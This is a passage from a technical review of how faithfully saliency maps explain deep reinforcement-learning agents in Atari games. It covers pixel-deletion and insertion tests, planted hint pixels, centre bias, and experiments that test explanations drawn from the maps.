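| Relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
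| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Grad-CAM times plain gradient | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift | More than 10% | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | More than 10% | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | More than 10% | More than 10% |

Deleting the 100 or so pixels that plain gradients ranked highest, out of 7,056, was enough to ruin both agents' play. The deleted pixels included the ball in some frames and a few pixels of the lower bricks. This is the best evidence so far that the brightest pixels in an agent's plain gradient map matter to its play. Plain gradients also did better than SmoothGrad, a method intended to improve on them.

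The figures are less precise than they look, because each point comes from a single game. The weaker agent's score ranged from 32% to 200% of normal, with no trend, even when the Grad-CAM test deleted only a strip at the very top of the frame, which Helmboldt considers irrelevant to the game. For that agent, 5% of normal is only about two points, so a lucky bounce could lift a game above that threshold. The stronger agent's results were smoother. With plain gradients, its score first fell below 5% of normal at 1.5% deletion and stayed there from 4% deletion onwards, apart from a few small peaks.

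Helmboldt did not report a control run with randomly chosen pixels. If the ball covers four pixels, deleting 1.5% of the frame at random would remove the whole ball about once in 20 million frames, so plain gradients surely find the ball better than chance. But random deletion would also make small holes in the wall of bricks, and nobody knows how much those would hurt the agent's play. A control run would show how much of the damage comes from losing pixels the agent needs rather than from seeing an unfamiliar screen.

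Breakout also makes the test rather easy, because the ball is tiny and decisive. A program that deleted whatever had moved since the last frame would remove the ball and part of the paddle without using the network. It might do as well as relevance propagation, which needed only 21 and 35 pixels. A good deletion score therefore doesn't prove that a map explains the agent. The score is more convincing when the map also changes with the network's weights, because a motion detector's output would not.

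Deletion to black also cannot test pixels that are already black, which make up most of the screen. SmoothGrad's highest-ranked pixels were mainly in the empty area below the bricks, and blackening them changed nothing. Helmboldt suspects that SmoothGrad's added noise created large gradients there. But an agent may be sensitive to a ball appearing in that area, and a map that correctly marked it would score badly on this test. A fairer test would also brighten highly ranked black pixels and measure whether the agent played worse.

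The perturbation methods, RISE and LIME, instead mostly selected bricks in the middle and upper rows. Deleting these bricks often ruined the agents' play, although the ball and paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as reference points, and recommends using relevance propagation together with RISE. Alternatively, the agents may have failed because a wall with a large piece missing looked unlike anything they had met in training. In either case, plain gradients did not pick out these bricks, perhaps because a small change to a brick can have little effect even where removing a whole block has a large one.

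### Uncovering pixels in four games

Huber and colleagues chose the opposite test, insertion, because they thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation maps are made. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time. A higher score means the output rose faster. They used the same four games, again with 1,000 states from each, and compared every method with random maps.

The test used two kinds of cover, black and random noise, and measured the chosen action's value and its advantage separately. The table shows some of the results for Ms. Pac-Man. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures the chosen action's value, while SARFA measures how a patch affects the agent's preference for that action over the others.

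| Map | Action value, black cover | Action value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

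Occlusion with black had the highest score in the first column and did worse than a random map in the second. Occlusion with grey did the reverse. A map's score therefore depended heavily on whether the researchers had covered pixels in a similar way when making and testing it. Occlusion was generally better for the action value and SARFA for the advantage. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that the researchers looked at, SARFA never marked the game's score, while the other methods often did. This makes sense because the score reflects how well the game is going but isn't needed for choosing a direction.

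In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps had the highest advantage scores under noise cover in the main experiment. The margins were tiny (0.40 against 0.38 and 0.89 against 0.87) and the scores varied greatly between states, so it is fair to conclude that no method did better than guesswork there. Occlusion with grey later reached 0.66 in Frostbite, so the marked pixels could beat random ones if the method suited the test. The failures are more striking because Huber and colleagues had chosen the settings for each method by trying 4,918 combinations on a similar insertion score.

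Some agents assigned a higher value to a completely covered frame than to the real one. A classifier usually has little confidence in a blank image, so its confidence can rise as the object is uncovered. An agent's value estimate may already be high for a blank screen, and uncovering an approaching ghost should then lower it. An insertion test that gives higher scores for rising values would therefore give a map a lower score for marking the ghost.

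Huber and colleagues left out gradients because they were interested in methods that work without access to the network's weights. Helmboldt's thesis, a few months later, included them, but for only one game and one kind of deletion. Adding plain gradients to the four-game test would be straightforward, and noise cover would probably be fairer to them than black. Uncovering an empty patch on a black screen changes nothing, but uncovering it on a noisy screen shows the agent that no ball or enemy is there, so a gradient map that correctly marks the patch could raise its score.

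### Planting the answer in the frame

In all these tests, researchers infer which pixels matter from the agent's reaction to an unusual frame. They can avoid some of the guesswork by making the agent's choice depend on a known part of the frame and checking whether the map marks that part.

Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, showing which action a strong expert agent considered best. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints, and a control set with random values in the same pixels. The first set could succeed by using the hints, while the control agents had to rely on the rest of the frame. After three million frames, both sets scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

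In all three games, the perturbation maps showed a clear difference between agents with and without useful hints, and those with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels. This is good evidence that the maps can expose a large, simple shortcut, but not that they can correctly rank the ball, the paddle and the bricks by importance in a normal agent. The hint-reading agents also responded to the ball in some frames, but nobody knew in advance how strongly they should.

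Greydanus and colleagues then showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 15 students thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the hint-reading agent and 18 chose the control agent. The maps helped, but a quarter of the students still chose the wrong agent. The experiment tested how people read the maps, so it isn't evidence for or against their faithfulness.

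The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with plain gradients, although it would be a good test of them. It could measure the share of a map's brightness that falls on the hint pixels. That share should be large for the hint-reading agent and small for the control agent, because the control agent's hint pixels change at random and training should teach it to ignore them. Any brightness left on those pixels would directly measure the noise. Kim and colleagues ran a weaker test by adding a useless patch to photographs. The patch was the same in every image, so training put less pressure on the network to ignore it.

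### A console with known workings

In June 2026, Maier and colleagues published a differentiable Atari console, which provides another kind of known answer. They wrote two versions, and both match an established emulator on 64 games in every pixel and every byte of memory.

One demonstration uses Space Invaders, where moving the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, so a saliency map made from it would show the joystick as having no effect. The gradient is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so a tiny change to the joystick signal doesn't move the cannon by a tiny amount.

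Maier and colleagues fixed this by treating the position as continuous when computing the gradient, without changing the game. The new gradient fell entirely on the cannon. It correctly had equal and opposite values for right and left, and zero for up and down. But this gradient is no longer the derivative of the real console, and the researchers had to choose how to smooth the position. They could tell their choice was good because they already knew how the joystick worked.

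The example proves that a plain gradient can completely miss a real cause, even in a machine with no learned weights and no noise. It doesn't show how often this happens in an agent's network, whose outputs usually change smoothly with the pixels. Maier and colleagues did not study a learned agent, and knowing the game's program doesn't reveal why an agent moves left. Researchers could extend the work by connecting the console to a hand-built network with a simple rule, such as moving towards the ball. They would then know what determines the player's moves as well as how the game works.

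### Why agreement with people is a poor test

Some researchers compare an agent's maps with records of where people look. Maier and colleagues describe one such study of Atari agents and call human gaze "a behavioural surrogate", because it isn't the agent's own computation. Huber and colleagues make a similar point about a chess study that compared the pieces marked by saliency maps with those experts considered important. Such agreement is useful evidence that a map is plausible to people, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful to the agent.

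A person playing Breakout would mostly watch the ball, but a faithful map of the hint-reading agent should mark the hint pixels at the top of the frame. A map that matched human gaze would hide the agent's reliance on those pixels, which is the fault the researcher needed to find. Such a map would also miss the role of the upper bricks in Helmboldt's experiment, if the agents do rely on them as reference points.

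A map can also agree with human gaze without containing any information about the frame, because people tend to look at the middle of a scene. Suppose 60% of the points that people look at fall in the central quarter of the screen, and a map simply colours that quarter white and the rest black. A common score is the AUC, here the chance that a point someone looked at is brighter than a randomly chosen point, with ties counting as half. The calculation is

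0.6 × 0.75 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.675.

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the white square appears to predict human attention. An untrained DQN should also do better than chance, because its architecture makes its average gradient map brighter in the middle. Centre bias, though a flaw, could therefore make a map look more human and more believable.

A simple correction is to take the comparison points from places where people looked in other frames, rather than from anywhere on the screen. Those points are just as likely to be in the middle, so the white square's score falls to 0.5. The corrected score shows whether the map follows what people look at in each frame, but not whether the agent uses the same things.

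### What no reading of the map can recover

Some questions have no answer in a gradient map, however carefully someone reads it. Take a network with one pixel, x, and the output

f(x) = c + |x − c|,

where c is a constant between 0 and 0.6. Two ReLUs are enough to build it, since |x − c| = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(c − x). At x = 0.6, the output is 0.6 and the derivative is 1 for every such value of c. But if the pixel goes black, the output becomes 2c.

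With c = 0.1, deleting the pixel lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.2. With c = 0.3, deleting it leaves the output unchanged, and with c = 0.5, deleting it raises the output to 1. All three networks have the same output and the same gradient map for this image, so nobody can tell from the map which effect deletion would have. Averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image doesn't help if the noise rarely takes the pixel below c.

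Integrated gradients gets this example right, because it follows the output all the way from black to the actual image. It fails when two pixels carry the same information. Compare a simple average, f, with the saturated output from earlier, g, at x₁ = x₂ = 1:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The functions f and g both have an output of 1, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score of 0.5 in both cases. Deleting one pixel halves the output of f but has no effect on g. The scores add up to the total effect of deleting both pixels, but they don't determine the effect of deleting either one alone. This limit is separate from the one Srinivas and Fleuret proved for complete maps.

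These are worst cases, and the problem may be milder in trained agents. In Breakout, removing the pixels with the largest gradients was damaging, although the gradients alone could not have guaranteed this. To find out how deleting particular pixels affects an agent's output, one can delete them and run the network again.

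## Tests of explanations of behaviour drawn from the maps

Deleting pixels can show that they affect an agent's output, but not that the agent is aiming the ball at a tunnel. An agent might depend on the pixels around a tunnel because it aims there, or because a tunnel usually means that more points are coming. It might also have memorised a series of moves and use the shape of the wall to track how far through the series it is. A saliency map could be bright on the tunnel in all three cases, so researchers have to change the game to find out which explanation is right.

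### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers for claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps, and found 46 in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. The survey included object maps, which cover one whole object at a time, and attention maps, which come from a mechanism inside the agent.

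| Type of map | Claims | Offered an explanation of behaviour | Tested it by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The claims in the gradient row come from very few papers. Seventeen of the 21 are from Yang and colleagues, whose maps show the gradient of an attention score rather than of an action value or a policy. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how people generally read plain gradient maps.

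Yang and colleagues drew ambitious conclusions from saliency maps of an agent playing the driving game Enduro. In Enduro, an agent that has passed enough cars earns nothing more until the next day. Their agent stopped driving at that point while the map highlighted the flags that signal success, and they concluded that it recognised the flags as a sign of zero reward. Later the agent set off early while the map highlighted the sky and mountains, and they concluded that it recognised dawn from the colours. Both explanations could be right. The first would be easy to test by showing the flags mid-race, and the second by recolouring the sky.

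They offered another explanation even though they noticed no change in how the agent drove. When 13 cars remained, the highlighted area in one map moved from the cars to the mileage board, and they compared the agent to a runner celebrating before the finish.

One of the three tested claims is that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, which Annasamy and Sycara suspected from object maps. In a simple test, they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent carried on without eating it.

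### Turning a bright patch into a hypothesis

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every explanation in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has learned to recognise, and what it does as a result. Their Breakout example is that the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

This wording makes it clearer what to test, but a researcher still needs a rival explanation and a result that would count against the hypothesis. For the tunnel, the work could go like this:

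1. Choose the measure of brightness in advance, such as the average score in a box around the tunnel over 100 frames.
2. Name a rival. Perhaps the agent tends to send the ball to the far left whether or not there is a tunnel.
3. Start many games from the same ball and paddle positions, with a tunnel on the left, a tunnel on the right, or an unbroken wall.
4. Count how often the agent's next hit sends the ball to each side.
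5. Compare each side with and without a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit a side more often when the tunnel is there, while a habit would give the same count either way.

Suppose the counts per 100 hits came out as follows.

| Wall | Ball reaches the far left | Ball reaches the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30 | 10 |
| Tunnel on the left | 50 | 8 |
| Tunnel on the right | 28 | 11 |

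This made-up agent has a habit of hitting to the left. It also responds to a tunnel on the left but ignores one on the right, so it would be wrong to say that it aims at tunnels in general or that it only has a habit.

Some explanations need rewording before anyone can test them. Atrey and colleagues object to the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because it is unclear what observation would refute the claim. A testable version might be that the agent shoots just as often when a diver replaces an enemy.

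### Moving the bricks

Atrey and colleagues tested their tunnel hypothesis with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state researchers can edit. The game draws the edited frame itself, whereas blurring a patch produces a frame that would never occur in normal play. They trained actor-critic agents with the DQN's convolutional design for 40 million steps on Breakout and Amidar.

One test started with a Breakout frame whose perturbation map was bright around a tunnel. Mirroring the bricks from left to right did not produce the same pattern of brightness around the mirrored tunnel, and neither did mirroring the ball and paddle as well. When the bricks were slid sideways, the tunnel was dimmer if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the pattern.

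They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, so it did not show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. Their evidence was a few example frames, and they reported no gradient-map results for the bricks. They also judged the hypothesis by the maps rather than by where the agent sent the ball.

### Must the brightness follow the tunnel?

The test assumes that if an agent has learned to recognise tunnels, its maps should look much the same around a tunnel after it has been moved. But an agent with separate fully connected weights for each part of the screen can learn about tunnels on the left without learning about tunnels on the right. A faithful map for the made-up agent above might well be bright on a left-hand tunnel and dark on a right-hand one.

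Brightness can change even when an agent aims at every tunnel. Let p be the paddle's position and t the position from which it could send the ball into the tunnel, somewhere to the left. Suppose the agent's preference for moving left is

z = min(1, (p − t)/5).

If the paddle has to move 3 pixels, z is 0.6 and its derivative with respect to t is −0.2. If it has to move 10 pixels, z is at its maximum of 1 and the derivative is zero. The tunnel's pixels affect z only through t, so they are dark in the gradient map in the 10-pixel case, although the agent heads for the right spot in both cases.

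The network's layout also complicates the interpretation of a plain gradient map. In an untrained DQN, moving a tunnel from 8 pixels inside the side of the frame to the middle would make its typical gradient about 1.7 times as large.

Mirroring the whole frame is a fairer test than sliding the bricks. Let R be the operation that mirrors a frame, and let i′ be the mirror image of pixel i. If the agent treats left and right alike, its score for moving left in frame x equals its score for moving right in the mirrored frame:

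f_left(x) = f_right(Rx).

Differentiating both sides gives

∂f_left/∂xᵢ (x) = ∂f_right/∂xᵢ′ (Rx).

If a network treats the two sides alike, mirroring the frame and swapping the left and right actions must mirror the gradient map exactly. Sliding the bricks does not give an exact prediction, because the side walls stay where they are and the tunnel's distance from the ball changes.

The mirrored frame is therefore good evidence that this agent did not treat all tunnels alike, but it is not evidence that the original tunnel was unimportant or that the original map was wrong.

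### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves through a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the current score to decide which move to make next. They tested the hypothesis that the score guides the agent along similar paths in each game.

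They changed the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. They measured the average brightness in a 25-by-15 box around the score. Then they calculated how closely changes in the agent's reward matched changes in that brightness, both relative to the unaltered game.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, gradient maps |
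|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 0.149 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.261 |

In the main results, which concern object maps, the changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps did not determine how the agent would behave. In an appendix, they report similar trends for gradient maps, with slightly higher correlations in three of the four cases. Even at the highest correlation, 0.286, changes in brightness account for only about 8% of the variation in the changes in reward.

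The statistical significance of these figures is doubtful. The main text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. All four gradient-map correlations have p-values below 0.00001. The p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence because they match what 1,000 independent observations would give, and successive moments of a game are closely related. After an early death, the researchers set the brightness to zero and held the reward at its last value, so deaths altered both measures at once, which could by itself produce a correlation.

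The experiment is weaker evidence against the maps than it first appears. An agent that relies on the score could remain equally sensitive to the digits when they are wrong, just as a driver who relies on a speedometer may look at it as often after it breaks but will drive worse. We would therefore expect the digits to stay equally bright in such an agent's maps while its play gets worse.

Changing the score affected the agent's play, so the maps correctly indicated that the score display mattered, but they could not show whether the agent used it as a place marker. To test that, a researcher could show the agent the score it normally has at a different point in its route. If the agent uses the score as a place marker, it should start making the moves that belong to that other point.

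### Near and distant enemies

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that Amidar's enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To check, they recorded each enemy's brightness and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of one game.

With object maps, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, with no consistent direction. With gradient maps, they ranged from −0.145 to −0.055. Closer enemies were therefore slightly brighter in the gradient maps, but distance accounted for at most about 2% of the variation, so the relationship was much weaker than it had seemed from watching the maps.

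However, a linear correlation can understate a real effect. Suppose an enemy is fully bright on the map when it is within the nearest 2% of the distance range and dark otherwise. If all distances are equally common, the correlation is only −0.24, although distance completely determines brightness. Comparing very close enemies with all the others would be a better test of whether the agent reacts to immediate danger.

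The researchers then moved enemies closer to the player or further away. With object maps, the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, so they found no sign that distance affected brightness. For gradient maps, the results table lists a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly 0 for every enemy. These zeros look like the product of a failed calculation, because a correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, and the correlation would be undefined if the brightness never varied. Atrey and colleagues interpret the zeros as showing that distance had no effect, but they are not evidence about gradient maps.

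Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore what an agent might be doing, not to explain what it does. Their case for testing explanations is convincing. Their experiments provide less evidence about plain gradient maps, because the Breakout test has no gradient results, the Amidar score test is hard to interpret, and the test of moved enemies appears to have failed.

### Tracking objects through training

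Beylier and colleagues offered a more constructive answer in November 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They track each object's total brightness through training, and they also compare agents trained under different conditions and check the differences against behaviour.

One study compared two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two that learn action values, DQN and QR-DQN, in Breakout. Early in training, brightness in the maps moved from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Later, in maps made by relevance propagation, the bricks' share of the brightness rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

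Beylier and colleagues tested whether DQN and QR-DQN rely more on the bricks than A2C and PPO do by changing the bricks' colour. As predicted, the performance of DQN and QR-DQN collapsed at some points in training, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The control is also relevant to Zahavy and colleagues' suggestion that DQN relies on the score digits in Breakout. Recolouring the digits did not harm these DQN agents' performance. But the number was still readable, so the agents might still have used it.

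Beylier and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to look for the cause. DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored past moments, called a replay buffer. The researchers suspected that repeated use of rare but informative moments made the agents depend on particular arrangements of bricks. They trained three agents at each of several buffer sizes, from 100 to 1,000,000 moments. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, even at similar scores. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

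### Two balls in Pong

Beylier (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, had already reported that agents' attention developed in similar phases across variants of a game. The later study used three versions of Pong:

- **One ball:** the agent gains or loses points as in ordinary Pong.
- **Distractor:** a second ball bounces around but never affects the reward.
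- **Dual:** the agent gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it, as well as playing for points with the first.

With 50 agents per version, those trained with the distractor favoured the first ball, and those trained on the dual version favoured the second. The separation between the two groups was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials with two balls. The agents interacted most with the ball that had been brighter in their maps. Agents trained with the distractor still sometimes played the second ball, which had also kept some brightness. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained new agents.

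This is good evidence that the totals can show which ball an agent has learned to follow. The maps also pointed to the distractor's continuing influence on play, which the researchers might have missed because it was not directly visible in the reward.

The evidence from the simulated arm that presses buttons is weaker. The moving buttons were brighter in the maps than the fixed ones (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group), but the agents trained with them also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. Some of the difference in brightness could therefore come from how well the agents had learned rather than from whether the buttons moved.

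### How well plain gradients reproduced the findings

Beylier and colleagues repeated these comparisons with plain gradients of the last hidden layer. For the Atari games, they used five agents per algorithm.

| Finding | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN favour the bricks in Breakout | Yes | Yes, though the sizes of the shares differ |
| Each algorithm has a distinct pattern | Yes, in four games | Yes, in the two games repeated |
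| Pong agents favour the ball that suits their training | Yes, clearly | Yes, but less distinctly |
| Moving buttons are brighter than fixed ones | Yes, p = 0.009 | Higher on average, but inconclusive |
| The agent's score display is prominent in Pong | Less so | More so |

For the buttons, Beylier and colleagues report only p > 0.01 for plain gradients. The exact p-value may be just above 0.01, so the two methods might disagree less than the verdicts suggest.

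Plain gradients reproduced the main comparisons in the games, but were less reliable for measuring how much each object mattered. The hidden-layer gradients also leave out the weights between that layer and the outputs, so they show what the layer responds to even if the agent's choice of action barely depends on it.

### What the totals average out

Adding up an object's scores over many pixels and frames makes the total steadier. Because the gradient maps contain absolute values, random noise adds a nearly constant amount to the total instead of cancelling out.

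If each pixel's noise is independent and follows a bell curve around zero, the total absolute noise for a four-pixel ball over 50 frames (200 values) typically varies by about 5% from one set of frames to another. For bricks covering 1,000 pixels, it varies by about 0.3%. These totals are stable enough to compare, but they still include all the brightness that noise adds. Real noise is often similar in neighbouring pixels and successive frames, so it would average out more slowly.

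Other errors depend on what varies in the data:

| Source of error | Does it average out? |
|---|---|
| Flicker between frames | Mostly, over enough different frames |
| Differences caused by the random start of training | Partly, over several agents |
| A grid from strides | Mostly for objects that move around, less so for small fixed ones |
| Brightness where an object could appear but hasn't | No, because it recurs in every frame |
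| Centre bias | No, because it favours the same places in every frame |

Centre bias would distort a comparison between objects in one agent, but could cancel in a comparison between agents. Suppose the network's layout doubles the gradients on a ball near the centre in both agents and leaves those on the bricks unchanged. Agent A is equally sensitive to both objects, while agent B is three times as sensitive to the bricks. Agent A's map would wrongly show twice as much sensitivity to the ball as to the bricks, but the ratio of brick to ball gradients would still be three times as high in agent B as in agent A.

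| Agent | Undistorted totals (ball, bricks) | Undistorted share on bricks | Totals with centre bias (ball, bricks) | Measured share on bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 50% | 2, 1 | 33% |
| B | 1, 3 | 75% | 2, 3 | 60% |

A researcher who looked only at agent A would wrongly conclude that the ball matters twice as much as the bricks. Comparing the agents works better. The ratio of bricks to ball is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and it is correct that B's ratio is three times A's. The shares and the exact difference between them are still wrong.

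The bias cancels only if it multiplies each object's brightness by the same factor in both agents. Beylier and colleagues help make this likely by using the same frames and the same convolutional design for the algorithms they compare in each game. But the bias could still differ between agents if training strengthened the outer parts of one network more than another's. It would also differ between conditions if an object were in the middle of the frame in one and near the edge in the other. A constant amount of added noise would not cancel in a ratio either.

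The totals from untrained agents could serve as a baseline, because any centre bias in them comes from the layout. Dividing later totals by the untrained ones would remove a fixed bias but would not correct for changes in that bias during training.

Even accurate saliency totals would not show whether an agent aims at tunnels. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that labelling objects can hide relationships such as distance and speed. For Breakout they label the ball, paddle, bricks and score, and they label fixed objects by position, so a tunnel through the wall probably counts as bricks. The recolouring experiment shows that DQN's play depends on how the bricks look, but testing whether it aims at a tunnel would still require moving the tunnel and recording where the ball goes.
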